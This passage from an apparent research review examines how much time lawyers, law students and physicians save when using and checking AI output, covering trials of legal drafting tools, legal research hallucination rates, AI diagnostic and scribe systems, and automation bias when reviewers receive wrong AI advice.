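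The draft also reported "productivity" gains of 34% to 140%, which became 50% to 130% in the published article. These figures combine grades with minutes, so the minutes alone are a better guide to net time saved. Someone who finishes in 28% less time does 39% more work per hour, and if the work also earns a 28% higher grade, the combined gain is 78%. The 140% is well above that, so it probably depends on how the researchers combined grades and minutes, perhaps by averaging each student's ratio.

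Graders found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent, about as many as in the unaided work. If every student finished every task, each tool contributed to about 250 pieces of work, so even the work done with o1-preview contained at most four or five hallucinations per hundred pieces. These errors remained after students had reviewed the output, so they correspond to pm in the formula for net time saved, if the graders found them all.

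Accuracy in general improved much less than clarity, organisation and professionalism. Vincent's effect on accuracy was mixed, and o1-preview raised it only where students had to analyse a single document they had been given. This could make a supervising lawyer's job harder, because clumsy writing is often a sign of a careless memo, and AI removes the clumsiness without necessarily removing the mistakes.

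### Working without the tool afterwards

Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz (2026), all at Minnesota, investigated whether students who use AI understand the law less well afterwards. About 100 second- and third-year students took part in a three-hour experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks:

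- **Synthesis:** students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an obscure corner of property law and write a memo setting out the rule. One group used Gemini and the other worked unaided.
- **Comprehension:** everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
- **Application:** everyone had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's situation, without AI but with their own first memo to hand.
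- **Revision:** everyone had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini.

In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the researchers told the Gemini group to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, and then read the sources and check the output against them. The first task therefore comes fairly close to measuring how long AI-assisted work takes when checking is included.

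The Gemini group's synthesis memos were 50% to 70% better than the unaided group's, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. In the comments under Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), one of the researchers put the unaided group's average time at 69.46 minutes, and a reader of the paper put the Gemini group's at 61. The saving was only about 12%, the same as for the client memo in the GPT-4 trial two years earlier, although Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much better model. In both tasks, students had to read supplied sources before they could write anything reliable. The true saving may be larger, because the 75-minute limit probably cut some unaided students short.

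The sources came to fewer than 5,000 words, perhaps 25 minutes of reading, so the Gemini group had time to read them all. Whether they did is unknown, and the researcher acknowledged in the same discussion that the team cannot separate reading time from drafting time.

The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the Gemini group would do worse after losing access to AI, but that group did better on the application task. The advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first memo, which Schwarcz takes as evidence that Gemini helped students understand the rule.

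Students could consult their first memo during the application task, so the Gemini group had better notes to work from. Adjusting for the quality of those notes would remove the group's advantage whether it came from better understanding or from the notes themselves. The closed-book questions separate these explanations better. The researchers found no loss of comprehension on them, though six questions could easily miss a small loss. The experiment is good evidence against an immediate collapse in understanding, and weaker evidence that AI makes people better lawyers.

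Three hours is also too short to show long-term effects. The decline in skill Bainbridge described in process operators came from long periods without practice, and Schwarcz himself still bans AI for his first-year students because nobody has data on long-term skills.

In the final revision, students with weak drafts improved them with Gemini, while many with strong drafts made theirs slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects this happened because they were tired, had only 20 minutes, and trusted Gemini too much. AI editing can slightly change a sentence's meaning, and writers are poor at noticing this in their own text because they already know what they meant. He calls this speculation, and no one measured fatigue.

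The pattern could also be partly due to chance. Any grade involves some luck, so the students whose drafts scored highest were probably a little lucky, and equally good work would tend to score lower the second time. The lowest scores would tend to rise for the same reason. Every student revised with Gemini, so there was no group revising by hand to show how much of the change came from the tool. Schwarcz says strong students also benefited in the trial of o1-preview and Vincent, so the harm may be specific to polishing finished work in a hurry. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, he advises lawyers to limit their use of AI when they are tired or close to a deadline, although many will most want to use it then.

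### What the timings exclude

None of the three trials shows whether students checked every citation. In the GPT-4 trial, the researchers supplied the legal elements for the complaint and the cases for the memo, so only the handbook task required independent research. Someone drafting a real brief has to confirm that the cases exist and check what they say. The students also timed themselves, and were told to work as if for a fee-sensitive client and to stop once they would feel comfortable submitting the work to a supervising attorney.

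The timing therefore ended before the expert supervisor would have begun reviewing the work. This matters most for a lawyer who uses the tool herself, because her work has to be good enough to sign, not just good enough to give someone else to check.

A little extra checking would erase some of the savings. GPT-4 saved 29 minutes on the client memo, which rested on four cases. If the students who used it skimmed those cases, and a careful lawyer would have spent seven more minutes on each, almost the whole saving disappears. Extra checking is less likely to erase the saving on the contract, because the researchers supplied the terms and there were no cases to read. The trials therefore give stronger evidence of a real saving on routine drafting than on research memos.

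The students also faced little penalty for mistakes. Those in the GPT-4 trial received a flat $300, which sensibly gave them no reason to pad their hours, but no client could sue them and no judge could sanction them for an invented case, as judges have sanctioned practising lawyers. Bednar and colleagues paid more for better performance, which rewards a good memo but imposes nothing like the consequences of a serious error. L in the formula was therefore close to zero for every participant. A lawyer who is personally responsible for each citation would presumably check more and save less time.

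Other features of the trials could have led them to understate the savings. Choi and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because the students had only a few hours of training and a general-purpose model, and tools have improved since. Schwarcz also predicts that senior lawyers will gain more than juniors because they are better at judging whether an output is right. That seems likely for research in a lawyer's own field, but an experienced lawyer may write a painting contract in much less than 70 minutes, leaving less time to save. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Schwarcz says he would need at least 100 practising lawyers for three hours each to find out, and he hasn't found the funding.

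GPT-4, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro are all out of date, so their error counts are weak evidence about current tools. The reading times should stay useful for longer, because the length of a court decision doesn't depend on how accurate the model is.

### Timing the checking itself

A fourth experiment, on default judgments, comes closer to timing a reviewer's work. Courts can grant these judgments when the person sued doesn't respond. The Los Angeles County court receives as many as 30,000 requests for them a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted one. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and that in 10% the amount should have been lower.

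The tool reads a case file, which averages 55 pages, and recommends a finding on whether each of seven legal requirements is met. It also shows the reviewer the quotation or table behind each recommendation. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned some of them to use the tool, and had each student review 12 cases.

Students with the tool were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. They saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case. The saving was largest where the evidence could be anywhere in the file, so that finding a fact took much longer than confirming it. Checking the date of the last payment, which determines whether the creditor sued too late, took 34% less time. Checking the proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, which is in a predictable place, took only 7% less time, and that difference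 was not statistically significant.

In the experiment, students with the tool were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, and about two points less accurate on the seventh. The researchers don't claim that these differences are statistically significant. Most of the improvement over unaided review came from the tool, but the students' review, which took roughly four minutes per case, may still be worthwhile because a wrong judgment can cost someone part of their wages.

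Students caught most of the tool's mistakes. They also showed a small, measurable automation bias, accepting some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. The comparison was demanding for the tool because the unaided students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, longer than court staff get. With only four minutes per case, the tool might improve accuracy more and save less time.

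Highlighting passages in a legal document seems to help readers more than summarising it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of AI help on 206 law students reading legal complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues' summary of the results, highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A plausible reason is that highlights take readers straight to the original words, whereas careful readers of a summary still have to compare it with the complaint.

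#### An hour to check, twenty minutes to answer

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) is a test of AI research tools for Canadian case law. The researchers hired law students and a paralegal to write the model answers, which took two to three hours for a batch of eight questions, or 15 to 23 minutes a question. Experts later took more than an hour per question on average to judge whether the documents that the AI systems had retrieved were relevant. The researchers had expected checking to be faster, and they conclude that verification is a huge bottleneck in legal AI.

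The two figures measure different tasks, and the researchers say they did not run a controlled experiment. In the checking stage, the experts judged documents from three retrieval methods for every question. If each method returned ten documents and none overlapped, an expert had 30 court decisions to assess, at about two minutes each. A lawyer checking a single AI answer would open only the decisions it cites.

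The answering stage was also easier than it appears, because the eight questions in a batch were variations on one original question. Four of them kept its facts, so research for one could be reused for the others. The checking stage used a sample of 30 questions spread across provinces and legal issues, which allowed much less reuse. A fair test would randomly assign lawyers to two groups, have one research a set of questions unaided and the other verify one finished AI answer to each of the same questions, and compare their times and errors.

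The hour does show that assessing a set of whole decisions is slow, even for people with legal training. The Los Angeles reviewers had a specific sentence or table to confirm. A lawyer checking whether a tool has found all the important cases has a task closer to the Canadian one, and for that part of the work Williams's argument that checking amounts to redoing the research looks about right.

*CanLegalRAGBench* also cites Choi and colleagues as showing that AI legal research tools may improve quality but do not increase productivity. Choi and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with small and inconsistent changes in quality and large, consistent gains in speed. They also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, rather than a legal research tool.

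### How often legal tools are wrong

The value of checking also depends on p, the error rate. The best-known measurement for commercial legal research tools is by Magesh and colleagues (2025). As *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports it, tools from Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Searching a legal database before answering therefore helped, but at least one answer in six still contained an error, which is close to the one draft in five assumed in the example of the specialist's letter. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) starts from the same results, treats such errors as inherent, and concentrates on showing reviewers the omissions and unsupported claims in a summary.

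Newer figures cover research systems, so they do not show whether the commercial products have improved. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models, on questions about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support, and between 5% and 28% contained at least one that contradicted it.

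The results also show why unsupported claims are hard to catch. The system with the fewest, which used GPT-5, averaged about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. One answer in five contained an unsupported claim, but only about 1.5% of individual claims were unsupported. A reviewer who checked every claim would go through about 90 for each faulty answer found, and people tend to miss errors that rare.

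A single test set can also make a system look more reliable than it is. The share of that system's answers with an unsupported claim rose from 8% to 34% when it was tested on 71 new civil code questions written by a legal expert. Questions built on a false assumption were particularly difficult. When a question wrongly implied that the GDPR requires companies to file certain assessments in a public registry, many systems accepted the premise and explained the non-existent rule. A lawyer who shares the mistaken assumption would have little reason to doubt the answer.

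Reviewers have to fix more than unsupported claims. For *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with New Jersey's public defender office. Experienced defenders gave a small set of relevant briefs to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and asked it 100 questions. They found issues in 66% of the answers. Some answers contained hallucinations or incorrect references to the sources, while others missed legal nuances or were incomplete, wordy or irrelevant. Because the 66% covers all of these problems, it should not be compared directly with the 17% to 34% hallucination rates for Lexis and Westlaw.

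But it may be closer to what a supervisor experiences, since an answer that misses the point needs work even if every statement in it is true. In the example of the specialist's letter, careful review saves about ten minutes when one draft in five contains an error and a missed error leads to 120 minutes of extra work. If 66% of drafts contained an error, the saving would be less than a minute. Many of the problems the defenders complained about, such as wordiness, would take less time to fix than the 15 minutes the example allows for a correction. But a missed error in a criminal appeal could do far more harm than two hours of lost time.

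The office decided against generated answers and built a tool to search its own past work, including 2,896 appellate briefs from the last 25 years. The tool shows defenders the original passages, with short AI summaries to help them decide which briefs to open. Defenders rated passages for relevance over three rounds of testing and judged about two-thirds of them relevant. The researchers did not time the defenders' work, so the trial does not show how much time the tool saves.

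## Controlled experiments with clinicians who review AI output

The Minnesota trials timed law students only up to the point where a supervising attorney would have started reading their work. Some medical experiments study the review stage, in which a physician receives a finished draft and decides whether it can go to the patient.

### Reviewing a consultation after it has ended

AMIE is Google's experimental system for interviewing patients by text chat and suggesting diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests a version called g-AMIE, which may ask questions but may not give the patient a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI agent screens every reply for either before the patient sees it. When the chat ends, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient.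 A physician, who doesn't have to watch the chat live, later reads the drafts next to the full transcript and can edit any of them. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The same actor played each scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with a physician in the first few years of practice, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians worked under g-AMIE's rules, so they took the history, withheld their opinion and wrote the drafts. Twenty more-experienced primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers told these overseers to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians rated the drafts before and after editing.

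g-AMIE wrote the better drafts. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to automatic scoring by Google's Gemini model. The researchers warn that clinicians aren't used to interviewing by text or to withholding their opinion, so the gap is a poor guide to ordinary practice.

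Overseers spent about 40% less time on a g-AMIE case than physicians had spent on a full consultation by text in an earlier AMIE study. They spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. A clinic that replaced its nurse practitioners with g-AMIE would therefore save the nurse practitioners' time but none of the supervising physician's time.

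The 40% saving is a rough figure because it compares times from two separate studies, and its baseline is a typed consultation, which probably takes longer than a spoken one. It also leaves out follow-up consultations. Overseers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios and asked for another consultation in the rest. If each follow-up took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%.

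Seven of the overseers later filled in a modified NASA-TLX questionnaire and gave interviews. They described editing the drafts as mentally demanding, often because they were trying to write one document for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. The group was small and relied on memory, and the researchers call for better measurement of the load. The overseers still preferred g-AMIE's cases to the human clinicians', and rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of them.

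#### What the edits achieved

The overseers believed that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. But independent raters judged that the overseers' edits improved only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 diagnoses, left 43 about as good as before and made 13 worse. The overseers did better with the human clinicians' drafts, improving 12 of the physicians' diagnoses and 10 of the other group's.

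Part of this is to be expected when the drafts are good. If the right diagnosis already heads the list in four cases out of five, an editor has few chances to correct a mistake and many to introduce one. The researchers also mention regression towards the mean, a chance effect that may have influenced the law students' revisions too. It would make editing look less useful than it is for g-AMIE's drafts and more useful than it is for the weaker ones.

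Diagnostic quality also measures only part of what the overseers did. They often added a warning to seek urgent care or removed something the patient had never said. g-AMIE invented or distorted details in about 12.5% of cases, roughly as often as the human clinicians misremembered them, and the researchers found that overseers consistently corrected these errors. Reading the transcript is worth an overseer's time when it reveals an omission that affects the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

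The raters judged that overseers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. Some of these failures may be disagreements between doctors rather than errors. The overseers had no training in the task and no way to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance.

If the raters are right, g-AMIE's unedited drafts contained slightly better diagnoses than the versions the overseers edited. The drafts still need to be read, because the overseers also held back 6.7% of the messages, and 60 acted scenarios are too few to show how often review prevents a rare disaster. Many of the overseers' edits only shortened g-AMIE's prose or deleted its reasons for a diagnosis. An overseer who changed the text only where a mistake would alter the patient's care would finish sooner and might do less damage.

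#### Real patients, with a doctor watching

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. There, 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each chat live on a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, if the chat might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of them had to stop a chat, but with 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

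AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference in overall quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the clinicians who then saw the patients. But the clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cheaper.

This arrangement takes the time of two doctors. One sits through the chat and then talks to the patient to correct any errors, and the other holds the appointment as planned. The visit might be shorter because the clinician has read AMIE's summary, but every patient in the study used AMIE, so there are no ordinary visits for comparison. Vedadi and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate each reply from a chat agent within 15 minutes and later writes the summary for the patient. Live or nearly live supervision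 suits a first safety test. The 40% saving depends on reviewing later, which Google's researchers have so far timed only with actors.

### Time with an AI scribe

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians in a mock clinic in Toronto. Each saw four patients, played by members of the research team, and wrote up two visits by hand and two with an AI scribe. The researchers coded the recordings second by second. Documentation took 36.3% of the encounter by hand and 11.2% with the scribe. The scribe did not significantly shorten the encounter, measured from the start of the visit until the physician saved the note.

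| Average per encounter | Without scribe | With scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Typing during the conversation | 194 s | none |
| Typing after the conversation | 135 s | 99 s |
| Scrolling | 10 s | 40 s |
| All work after the conversation | 155 s | 209 s |
| Whole encounter | 923 s | 861 s |

Physicians typed for 230 fewer seconds per patient but finished only 62 seconds sooner. Most of the typing they gave up had overlapped with the conversation, and patients take as long to describe their symptoms whether or not the doctor is typing. Typing less during the conversation lets the doctor look at the patient and pay closer attention.

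Work after the conversation took almost a minute longer, although this increase narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06). Typing took up less than half of the 209 seconds. Clinicians spent the rest waiting about half a minute for the draft, scrolling through it, pasting it into the record and, presumably, reading it. The documentation measure covers typing, handwriting and pasting, so the 69.1% reduction leaves out most of the verification burden. The figures for the whole encounter include it.

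The trial is too small to settle whether scribes save time. Encounters varied by about four minutes either way, which could easily hide a real saving of a minute or two. Every physician saw the same four patients in the same order, taking notes by hand first and then using the scribe, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the tool from differences between the patients or from practice in the mock clinic. The scribes did not connect to the record system, which added copying and pasting that a better-integrated product would avoid.

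Editing can take longer than it did in Toronto. *For the record*, a review of 57 studies by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites simulations in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That would increase after-visit work from 2.5 to 4.5 minutes for a doctor who types her notes while the patient talks, as the Toronto physicians mostly did. A doctor who leaves all her notes until the evening and takes six or seven minutes over each would still save time.

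Whether these times are long enough depends on what is wrong with the drafts. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* reports errors in 31 of 44 scribe drafts, an average of 2.9 per draft. Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions, such as a note on an ear examination that didn't record which ear. O'Kane and colleagues cite lower rates from other work, in which omissions affected 3.45% of transcript sentences and hallucinations affected 1.47% of note sentences. But 44% of the hallucinated sentences could have changed a diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

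O'Kane and colleagues also have evidence that checking helps. In older research on dictated notes, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But professional transcriptionists did some of that checking, and a wrong word in dictated text is easier to see than a missing fact. Murray and colleagues measured time but did not grade the notes their physicians saved, so the physicians may have missed omissions in some of the 209-second reviews.

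### Asking a model for a diagnosis

Physicians who consult a language model about a difficult case have to judge its advice as well as think about the patient. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with conventional resources, and half of them also had a language model. Those with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and took 519 seconds per case, while the others scored 74% and took 565 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

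Later results are better for accuracy but less encouraging for time. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer in a second trial by the same group, which tested treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues gave physicians the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Their diagnoses improved in both cases, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either.

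These physicians still did the whole task themselves, so the time they spent on the model's advice was mostly extra, as it was for Bainbridge's operators. The later trials found that physicians in this position can gain accuracy, but there is little reason to expect them to save time.

### Errors planted in the output

Researchers can put known mistakes into AI output and count how many the reviewer misses. Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammograms before language models were in common use in clinics. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade of suspicion for cancer that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

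Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and they were wrong for 12 of the 40 images. A hospital would soon stop using a product with that error rate. But a lower error rate wouldn't necessarily make readers safer, because people tend to miss rare targets.

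Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edit them before "sending" them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. For each of these drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the problems, but one physician corrected all four.

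In the same experiment, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced cognitive workload, and 75% that they were safe to use. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the tool was working. The physicians were answering simulated messages. In practice, a family doctor who knows the patient might notice that a reply ignored her kidney disease, but would also have to deal with interruptions and waiting patients.

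#### Physicians given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Half could choose to consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could choose to consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

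The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, physicians with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much the errors themselves lowered scores. Correct advice presumably raised the first group's scores, which would explain part of the gap between the groups. Other studies do include a group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what they achieved unaided. It also reports that people defer to an AI more readily when its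 answer is harder to check independently. If so, a heavy verification burden leads to missed errors as well as lost time, because reviewers are most likely to skip the checks that would take longest.

AHRQ describes a related problem, functional fixedness, in which one plausible answer makes it hard to think of others. A planted diagnosis can therefore do harm even if the physician doubts it.

#### Mistakes the model made itself

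In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own mistakes instead of planted errors, which might be easier or harder to spot. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

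With CORA, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA didn't save time, because they had all answered the question before the review began.

In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer before CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small and the second rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 17% and 53%.

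Physicians in this study opened the sources and considered whether each one supported the answer, as careful reviewers should. The check was informative, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most reviewers found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. It failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. A lawyer can usually settle the point in question by reading the cited case, because that point is usually what the case says, whereas a textbook passage on rosacea can be accurate and still not apply to the patient described.

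#### Helping reviewers to notice

Adding explanations to AI recommendations has worked poorly as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work in which explanations made physicians agree with the suggested diagnosis more often, even though the explanations contained errors.

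Telling reviewers where to look worked better in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, which the researchers computed using three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

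A coloured light takes a second to read, so it adds very little to the reviewer's burden. But the result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand and three other models had a fair chance of detecting a problem. When a model makes an error on its own, perhaps because the published literature is misleading, the others may make the same error and show a green light.

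### How missed errors inflate the saving

Missing an error shortens a review session because the reviewer doesn't stop to correct it. If a study times only the session, the tool will therefore appear to save more time when reviewers are worse at finding mistakes.

The specialist's letter, which takes 30 minutes to write by hand, shows the size of the effect. Suppose again that she reviews quickly, that one draft in five has an error, and that a missed error later takes up 120 minutes of somebody's time.

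| Share of errors missed | Minutes on the clock | Saving on the clock | Later repairs, per letter | Real saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| One quarter | 12.25 | 17.75 | 6 | 11.75 |
| Two-thirds | 11 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 20 | 24 | −4 |

A reviewer who misses every error appears to save the most time but is the only one who loses time overall. If reviewers missed two-thirds of errors, the rate Biro and colleagues found, the measured saving would be 19 minutes a letter, but the actual saving would be 3 minutes.

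Biro and colleagues put errors in four of 18 drafts, close to the one in five assumed here. If only one draft in fifty had an error, a specialist who missed two-thirds of the errors would appear to save almost 20 minutes a letter but would really save about 18. When errors are that rare, the measured saving is nearly right unless missed errors have severe consequences. If each missed error led to 600 minutes of lost time, the real saving would drop to about 12 minutes a letter.

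Vedadi and colleagues timed the review and had its results graded, so their time saving can be tested in the same way. Overseers saved about a third of a consultation per case, counting follow-ups, but raters judged 43.3% of the resulting patient messages inadequate. Repairs would use up the saving if each of those messages later took a physician about three-quarters as long as a full consultation. Most would probably take less, since a missing sentence about when to come back takes a minute to add. A few could take far longer, and the study ended before any patient would have acted on the advice.

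## Trials and system logs of AI-drafted notes and patient messages

Since 2023, thousands of clinicians in US health systems have used AI scribes with real patients. The hospitals' system logs let researchers follow far more clinicians than the nine physicians filmed in Toronto, and for months instead of an afternoon.

### From the visit to the signature

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scribe works in Stanford's emergency department. The physician tells the patient about the recording and starts it in a phone app. Within minutes after the conversation ends, the software fills in four sections of the note: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The physician then reads the draft, corrects it, adds any necessary details that nobody said aloud,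 and signs. A separate statement in the note records that the physician told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the text.

Logs can miss silent reading. The standard method used by Epic, which supplies the record system, stops counting time after five seconds without activity, long enough to read about 20 words at an ordinary speed. The logged savings are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

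### Two randomised trials

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial with 66 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. All of them got an AI scribe from the company Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13. Researchers can therefore compare clinicians who have the scribe with colleagues who are still waiting, and each clinician with their own earlier weeks. The staggered start also suits a hospital that has already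 decided to buy the tool.

#### Time

At UCLA, physicians using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster, so a before-and-after study of the Nabla group alone would have made the time saved look almost twice as large as it was. Compared with the control group, Nabla reduced time per note by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX, another AI scribe, reduced it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

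Nabla's average saving of 23 seconds a note covers all the physicians' notes, but they used it in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds for each. Physicians used DAX slightly more often, in 33.5% of visits, so low use doesn't explain why it saved less. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compared the two products directly and put Nabla ahead by 7.8%, with an interval that only just excludes zero. The gap might be a real difference between the products or partly luck.

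The Wisconsin saving was larger. Clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less on notes each day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes. All had said they were willing to use it, and they typically saw about 50 patients a week, so they had more reason to use it and more notes to use it for than less willing or less busy clinicians would.

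The Wisconsin result for after-hours work is much less reliable than the one for notes. The first analysis found that after-hours work fell by 30 minutes a day, but the researchers had converted each clinician's figures to an eight-hour working day, which produced some extreme values. For example, an hour of paperwork on a day with one hour of clinic becomes eight hours. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the fall shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes barely changed in a similar check. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* nevertheless reports that the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day, which matches the first figure for after-hours work rather than the more reliable one for notes.

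Karandeep Singh, the chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, wrote in a post that OncoDaily republished that the savings in the two trials were 7 to 22 minutes a day. He added that some of these figures may be too high because they rely on Epic's measures of time.

#### Task load

UCLA physicians rated their workload on the 400-point Physician Task Load Index. Compared with the control group, scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX (interval 7.9 to 71.9) and by 31.7 with Nabla, whose interval just includes zero. The DAX group, which saved no measurable time, therefore reported at least as much relief as the Nabla group, which did save time. Physicians might find it less tiring to correct a note than to write one, or to talk to a patient without having to memorise the details. They also knew which group they were in, and people tend to rate their work more favourably when they have just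 received a tool they hoped for.

UW Health says task load also improved in Wisconsin. Afshar and Baumann's team later interviewed ten of the clinicians, who described feeling less stressed and paying more attention to patients. Seven were very positive about the scribe, and the other three had mixed but improving views.

#### Exhaustion

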